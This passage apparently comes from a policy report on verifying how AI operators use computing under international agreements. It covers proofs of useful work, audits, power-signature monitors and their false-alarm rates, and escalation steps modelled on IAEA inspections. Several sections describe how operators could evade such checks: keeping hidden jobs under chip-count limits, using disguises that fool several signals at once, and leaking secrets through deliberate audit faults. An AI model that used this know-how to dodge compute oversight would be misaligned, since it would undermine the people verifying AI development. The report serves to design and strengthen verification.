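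Differences in skill make such forecasts less reliable. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently researchers use computing on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The researcher, human or AI, chose and interpreted the experiments, while a fixed AI system wrote the code. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). Judged against the model, an honest expert would appear to have wasted more than half of the computing. Frontier models' efficiency on these tasks has also doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a forecast based on last year's methods would leave an operator using the latest ones much room for padding.

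All these tests penalise honest failure, because a failed run, like a padded one, uses a lot of computing and produces little. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 declared research jobs contain heavy padding, and that the performance test flags all of them. If 30% of the other 950 produce poor results, the test also flags 285 honest jobs, and 85% of its flags are wrong. Companies that faced penalties for such flags would choose predictable projects and avoid any that might fail.

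Operators could reduce this problem by declaring in advance what question an experiment is meant to answer, which results would count for and against the idea, and when they would stop. The verifier could then check whether the job answered the question, whatever the answer was. An honest failure usually leaves other traces, such as attempts to fix what went wrong and a later change of plan. An operator could invent a pointless question and answer it properly, so somebody would still have to judge the question.

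### What cryptographers mean by useful work

Cryptographers have a method called "proof of useful work", but they define "useful" more narrowly than a regulator would. The method grew out of Bitcoin, in which computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions. Each miner hashes one guess after another until a result starts with enough zeros. The winning guess shows that the miner probably did a great deal of work, but has no other use. A proof of useful work would replace the guessing with a calculation that somebody wanted anyway.

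*Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) describes a 2017 paper by Ball and colleagues as the first formal attempt at proof of useful work. Ball and colleagues called the work useful because miners could choose which problem to solve. But a miner had to solve many versions of the problem to prove that it had solved one, and in a 2018 version Ball and colleagues withdrew all their claims about usefulness.

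Komargodski and colleagues chose matrix multiplication because AI systems already do so much of it. A miner that wants the product *AB* goes through four steps:

1. It hashes the two matrices together with a fresh random number, and uses the result to generate two matrices of noise, *E* and *F*.
2. It multiplies (*A* + *E*) by (*B* + *F*) in small blocks.
3. It hashes the intermediate results. If a hash falls below a set threshold, the miner has a winning proof.
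4. It subtracts the effect of the noise to recover *AB*.

Removing fully random noise at the end would take two more full multiplications, so Komargodski and colleagues build the noise from much thinner matrices. For 10,000 by 10,000 matrices and noise built from matrices 100 columns wide, removing the noise takes about 4% as many multiplications as the product itself. The proof has to cover the intermediate results because a miner could otherwise choose two matrices of zeros, multiply only the simple noise and finish early.

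With this protection, multiplying zeros should take as much work as multiplying anything else, although the scheme's security rests on an unproved conjecture. Miners then earn as much for a worthless product as for a valuable one, which makes the competition fair but means a verifier can't use the reward to judge whether the job was worth doing. The matrix version of *SEDULity* (2025), a blockchain design that mainly uses machine learning as its useful work, similarly requires the difficulty to be the same whatever the matrices contain.

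Komargodski and colleagues include economic value in their definition, and say that a task has a given value if somebody will pay that much for it. They argue that matrix multiplication qualifies because the AI industry spends so much on it. This argument applies to matrix multiplication as a whole, not to every matrix product a miner computes. Willingness to pay is also a poor measure of social value, since people pay for spam and weapons, and a miner can be its own customer. For a verifier, the method is most promising for compute accounting, where it could show that chips were busy without making them solve pointless puzzles.

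### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligent AI, or making it do what people intend. The company promised the team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Outsiders had no way to check this claim about the purpose of a large amount of computing.

They did not know how much computing OpenAI had secured, so they could not work out what 20% of it was. The promise also covered only a share of what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a company had 10,000 chips when it made such a promise and 100,000 two years later, the promised 2,000 chips would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI gave no yearly schedule, so a team that had received almost nothing after one year could not prove a breach. The announcement also did not define alignment research precisely. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer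 and a better product, so a company could count that work as either alignment research or product development.

In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had not kept the promise. People familiar with the matter told him that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team never came close to receiving the promised 20%. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team. Baker and colleagues cite Kahn's report as evidence that leading AI companies have sometimes fallen short of commitments to invest in safety.

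All this evidence came from people inside the company. A better pledge would have named a number of chip-hours per quarter, defined the eligible work and let an auditor see the job records. The auditor could then have reported a shortfall within months, without anyone having to resign. But even a company that kept such a pledge would have proved only that it used the computing time. A target for the amount of computing gives a company no reason to use it well, so an auditor would have to judge the research itself to know whether it was any good.

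### How well experts and AI models judge research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which is close to what that auditor would have to do. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

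Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% on the judgements they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and they estimate human agreement on those at 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of these pairs.

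With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, too much to rank the models against each other. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 only narrowly beat chance, and that no other frontier model clearly did. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so a high score on those tests does not guarantee good judgement about research.

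Fable 5 also did worse when both proposals addressed the same research question. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs that addressed different questions, but its overall score implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question in same-question pairs. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but an auditor judging whether a company chose a sensible way to pursue its declared purpose would also be comparing approaches to the same question.

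The human figure should be treated as cautiously as the models' score. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators confirmed that researchers with medium or weak confidence agreed about as often as chance, even after talking. The creator also accepted that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Each person spent less than an hour on each label, and a commenter put the time at about ten minutes per proposal. More time might have produced better judgements. An auditor would have more time, but would also have to judge the difficult cases, which Baig and colleagues discarded to reach 77%. The test also measures only agreement about proposals, since nobody carried out the research to see who was right.

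Other researchers have found the same gap between carrying out research and choosing it. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The proposals matched the scientists' broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches and likelihood of success. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,099 real research proposals because they worry that AI agents without good judgement will use large amounts of computing on flawed methods.

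A verifier could give an AI inspector finished work instead of proposals, but the inspector might judge it poorly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. Since AI systems now do much of the research at large AI companies, an AI inspector might overrate the work that most needs scrutiny. For now, human experts should make these judgements, and a verdict that a project was useless should lead to questions rather than punishment.

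Waiting is sometimes better than asking an expert. *TastyBench*, a LessWrong post, proposes measuring usefulness by how quickly a paper gathers citations:

*V* = d*C* ÷ d*t*

where *C* is the number of citations so far and *t* is time. A paper that had 10 citations after one year and 70 after three would score 30 a year. This needs no expert panel, and it favours practical improvements that many other researchers can build on. It also favours popular topics, and it gives no answer until long after the job has ended. Internal company research, which accounts for many of the largest jobs, gets no citations at all unless the company publishes it.

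## What to do when the evidence and the declaration disagree

A verifier who finds that a replay doesn't match the operator's records has to respond within days or weeks, usually without knowing what caused the mismatch. That is less time than an auditor has when doubting that a project was useful, since the auditor can wait a few years for more evidence.

### What a mismatch can mean

Suppose the verifier replays 30 segments of the medical company's training run, and one of them ends at the wrong weights. There are at least five possible causes:

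| Cause | Example | What a second look tends to show |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | A chip miscalculated | The mismatch disappears, or stays confined to one step |
| Software error | The two sides' programs round numbers differently | The mismatch recurs wherever the same software ran |
| Incomplete declaration | An engineer changed a setting and nobody recorded it | The corrected record replays properly |
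| Flawed test | The verifier allowed too little tolerance | Honest runs fail too |
| Deliberate deception | The company trained on undeclared data | Whatever the company can pass off as one of the other four |

Until somebody measures the error rate on current chips, a verifier will struggle to disprove a claim that hardware caused an isolated mismatch. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most 30 memory errors per billion device-hours. At that rate, the medical run's 6.9 million chip-hours would have about a one-in-five chance of containing any error, which would make hardware a weak explanation. But those studies counted only memory errors, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 undetected chip errors in a $100 million run.

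A verifier can also easily build a flawed test. Some models send each request to whichever of their parts is free, so the answer can depend on what else the chip was processing. Baker and colleagues explain that a verifier who replays one such request alone may get a different answer than an honest operator did. Physical measurements can also mislead. Kimpson and colleagues found that an A100's power management produces a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, which is within the range their detector uses to identify training.

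Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling these causes apart the "attribution problem". A verifier can't deter violations if it accepts every excuse, but false accusations will soon wreck the agreement if it treats every bug as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

### The false-alarm arithmetic

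In the power test on a single chip, Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate carried over unchanged to 100,000 chips, they would raise

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 alarms an hour

At half an hour per alarm, the verifier would need about 5,700 inspectors on duty day and night. If a company then started a hidden job on 4,000 chips and each chip raised an alarm, about 99% of that day's alarms would still be false.

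The real rate could be much higher or lower, because the chip was idle for most of the test. Alarms would also come in clusters. A software update might trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once, though inspectors could treat them as one incident.

The simplest remedy is to raise the alarm threshold. Kimpson tried thresholds that 1% to 10% of the reference recordings would exceed, and the monitor caught all 188 hidden episodes at every one. However, there is little room to raise the usual threshold of 0.629. The hidden run that most resembled declared work had scores as low as 0.658, so a threshold above that would start to miss parts of the run.

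Requiring independent signals to agree removes many more false alarms. If the verifier also checks network traffic, and that check wrongly flags 1% of honest work, about 110 false alarms an hour remain. A third signal of the same quality cuts the number to about one. But if each signal detects 90% of real violations, all three together detect only 73%. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) recommends combining imperfect tools to offset each other's weaknesses. That works best when any one signal can start an investigation, which in this example would catch 99.9% of violations but add the signals' false alarms together. Both detection figures assume that the signals fail independently, and an operator's disguise might fool several of them at once.

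Kimpson and colleagues combine evidence over time instead, using one power meter for a whole data centre. For each five-minute window, they estimate *p*, the share of honest windows that look at least as much like training, and turn it into a score:

*e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*)

The combined test multiplies the windows' scores together through the day and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. An ordinary window with *p* = 0.5 scores about 0.7, which lowers the product. A suspicious one with *p* = 0.01 scores 5, so five of those in a row are enough to raise an alarm. Raising an alarm for every window that suspicious would mean about three false alarms a day, whereas the combined test produced three in 2,000 simulated days. Combining the scores does delay detection. Against the best disguise found, the test caught 44% of training runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

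The verifier can also ignore scattered alarms, because a large job needs thousands of chips at once. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, about 32 of the 100,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment. Independent false alarms would almost never push the count above 100, so the verifier could set its limit there. A hidden job on 4,000 chips would far exceed that limit, but a job on 50 chips could stay below it indefinitely. At 40% utilisation, 50 H100s would do about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, about twice the compute used to train GPT-3.

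If too many alarms remain, the verifier can investigate a random 1% of them. It would then have a 95% chance of investigating at least one alarm from a violation that raised 300, but only a 1% chance of investigating a violation that raised one. Counting chips is a better tradeoff for most of the rules discussed here, because it mainly misses small jobs that those rules exclude anyway.

### How nuclear inspectors treat anomalies

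The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grades its concerns in the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary. An "implementation issue" is anything that needs clarification or follow-up. A "discrepancy" is an inconsistency within the records, or between the records and what inspectors observe. An "anomaly" is an unusual condition that might result from diversion of nuclear material, or a problem that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion about a state. *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a Pacific Northwest Laboratory report, attributes most anomalies and discrepancies to innocent causes.

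Some of the agency's rules would suit AI well. It treats denying inspectors access they are entitled to as a possible anomaly, so an operator can't avoid scrutiny by refusing to cooperate. It also doesn't ask states about unmatched shipments smaller than about 0.2% of a "significant quantity", the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium, that is 16 grams out of eight kilograms. If an AI treaty set its significant quantity at 10²⁵ FLOP, the same rule would let the verifier ignore mismatches of up to 2 × 10²² FLOP, or about 80 minutes of the medical company's run. The verifier would still have to add up the ignored mismatches, just as nuclear inspectors look for material that disappears a little at a time.

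The comparison with nuclear inspection fails at the last step because past computing can't be measured again. When a seal breaks or a camera shows something odd, nuclear inspectors can settle the matter by re-measuring the material. The verifier of a computing job has only the records and fingerprints made while it ran, and a gap in them may be permanent.

### From a mismatch to a finding

Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive steps, but leaves open what the steps should be. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and moving on to focused investigation and more intrusive checks. For the failed segment of the medical run, the procedure could look like this:

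1. **The operator explains.** The company gets a few days to respond. A standing commission of experts from both sides, which Baker and colleagues borrow from arms control, could clear up misunderstandings. A repair log helps the company much more if it committed to the log before the verifier asked.
2. **The verifier takes a second sample.** It replays the failed segment on a different machine and draws another 30 segments at random, which would very probably expose widespread falsification.
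3. **The verifier replays more of the run.** Replaying 50 segments on either side of the failed one would occupy a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips for about 29 days. The two sides can also use Verde's search to narrow down their disagreement.
4. **Inspectors visit the site.** They examine chips, seals and logs, and question staff. The IAEA can make a special inspection if it finds a state's explanations inadequate, but has to consult the state first. Baker and colleagues would also let more people read the confidential records, beginning with the operator's own employees and, if necessary, ending with the verifier.
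5. **The verifier issues a finding.** It reports an innocent cause, a violation or an unresolved case, and gives its reasons.

Cankaya hopes that such a procedure will always establish whether error or malice caused the mismatch. That seems unrealistic when the evidence may no longer exist. But if unresolved cases had no consequences, an operator could commit many small violations and make an excuse for each. Baker and colleagues propose partial penalties to deter this. If each unresolved case carried a tenth of the full penalty, ten of them would add up to the penalty for one proven violation. Honest operators would sometimes be penalized too, so the fraction should be small and based on how often honest operators fail in trials.

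In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the operator turn off its chips during the investigation. One failed replay would not justify this, because stopping 10,000 chips costs about $480,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour, the price Baker and colleagues use in their estimates.

### What an audit can give away

Each step exposes more of the operator's secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some agreements. The least revealing test outputs a single bit, yes or no. Baker and colleagues note that leaking a large model's weights could take terabytes of output, but a few kilobytes could contain an algorithm or some training data.

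The sealed computers in Cankaya's design belong to the operator, the verifier and a third party. A result leaves only if all three outputs agree, and both sides then get identical copies. If the audit finds no problem, the result can contain only the fingerprints that the verifier asked about, which it already has. The verifier's computer therefore cannot add a message.

The verifier's equipment can still block the result. Suppose someone has rigged it to give a wrong answer whenever the next binary digit of a secret is 1. The three outputs then disagree and no result is released, so the verifier can learn the digit from whether a result is released. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on how many such faults to tolerate and investigate if the verifier's equipment exceeds that limit.

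With 3,000 audits a day and no limit, the verifier could learn up to 3,000 bits a day. A limit of ten faults leaves about 2⁹⁴ ways to choose which audits fail, so the verifier could still learn about 94 bits a day. At either rate, extracting a terabyte-sized model would take millions of years, but extracting a 256-bit encryption key would take only three days even with the limit. The limit therefore protects weights well, but operators should keep keys and other short secrets out of the audit area.

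The choice of test matters as much as the length of its output. A test for whether the training code uses a particular new technique gives a one-bit answer, but that answer may be what a competitor wants to know. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple device can check that both sides have signed a program before the audit computers run it, so the operator can refuse any test unrelated to the agreed rules.

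### Guards against abuse by the verifier

A verifier that wanted the operator's secrets could also keep raising alarms until it gained access to the building. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification without restraint could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power.

One safeguard is to monitor only large-scale computing. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have about the same computing power as 33 H100s, so a rule that covered tens of chips would mean supervising consumer hardware. An agreement could also limit the number of inspections. The IAEA's routine inspections of a reactor may take at most 50 person-days a year, and the smallest sites get no more than one routine inspection a year. Under a similar limit for data centres, a verifier would have to use its visits only for its strongest cases. States can also reject individual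 IAEA inspectors, and the agency has rules to protect the confidential information it acquires.

The agreement should also separate checking from enforcement. Baker and colleagues urge caution about monitoring devices that can also switch chips off, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The verifier would send its finding to a separate body, which would decide on the penalty. This would slow the response and might let an operator's allies block it, but those drawbacks are acceptable for most violations. Because an emergency pause can't wait for a vote, the agreement could let the verifier order one lasting a few days and require the other parties' approval to extend it.
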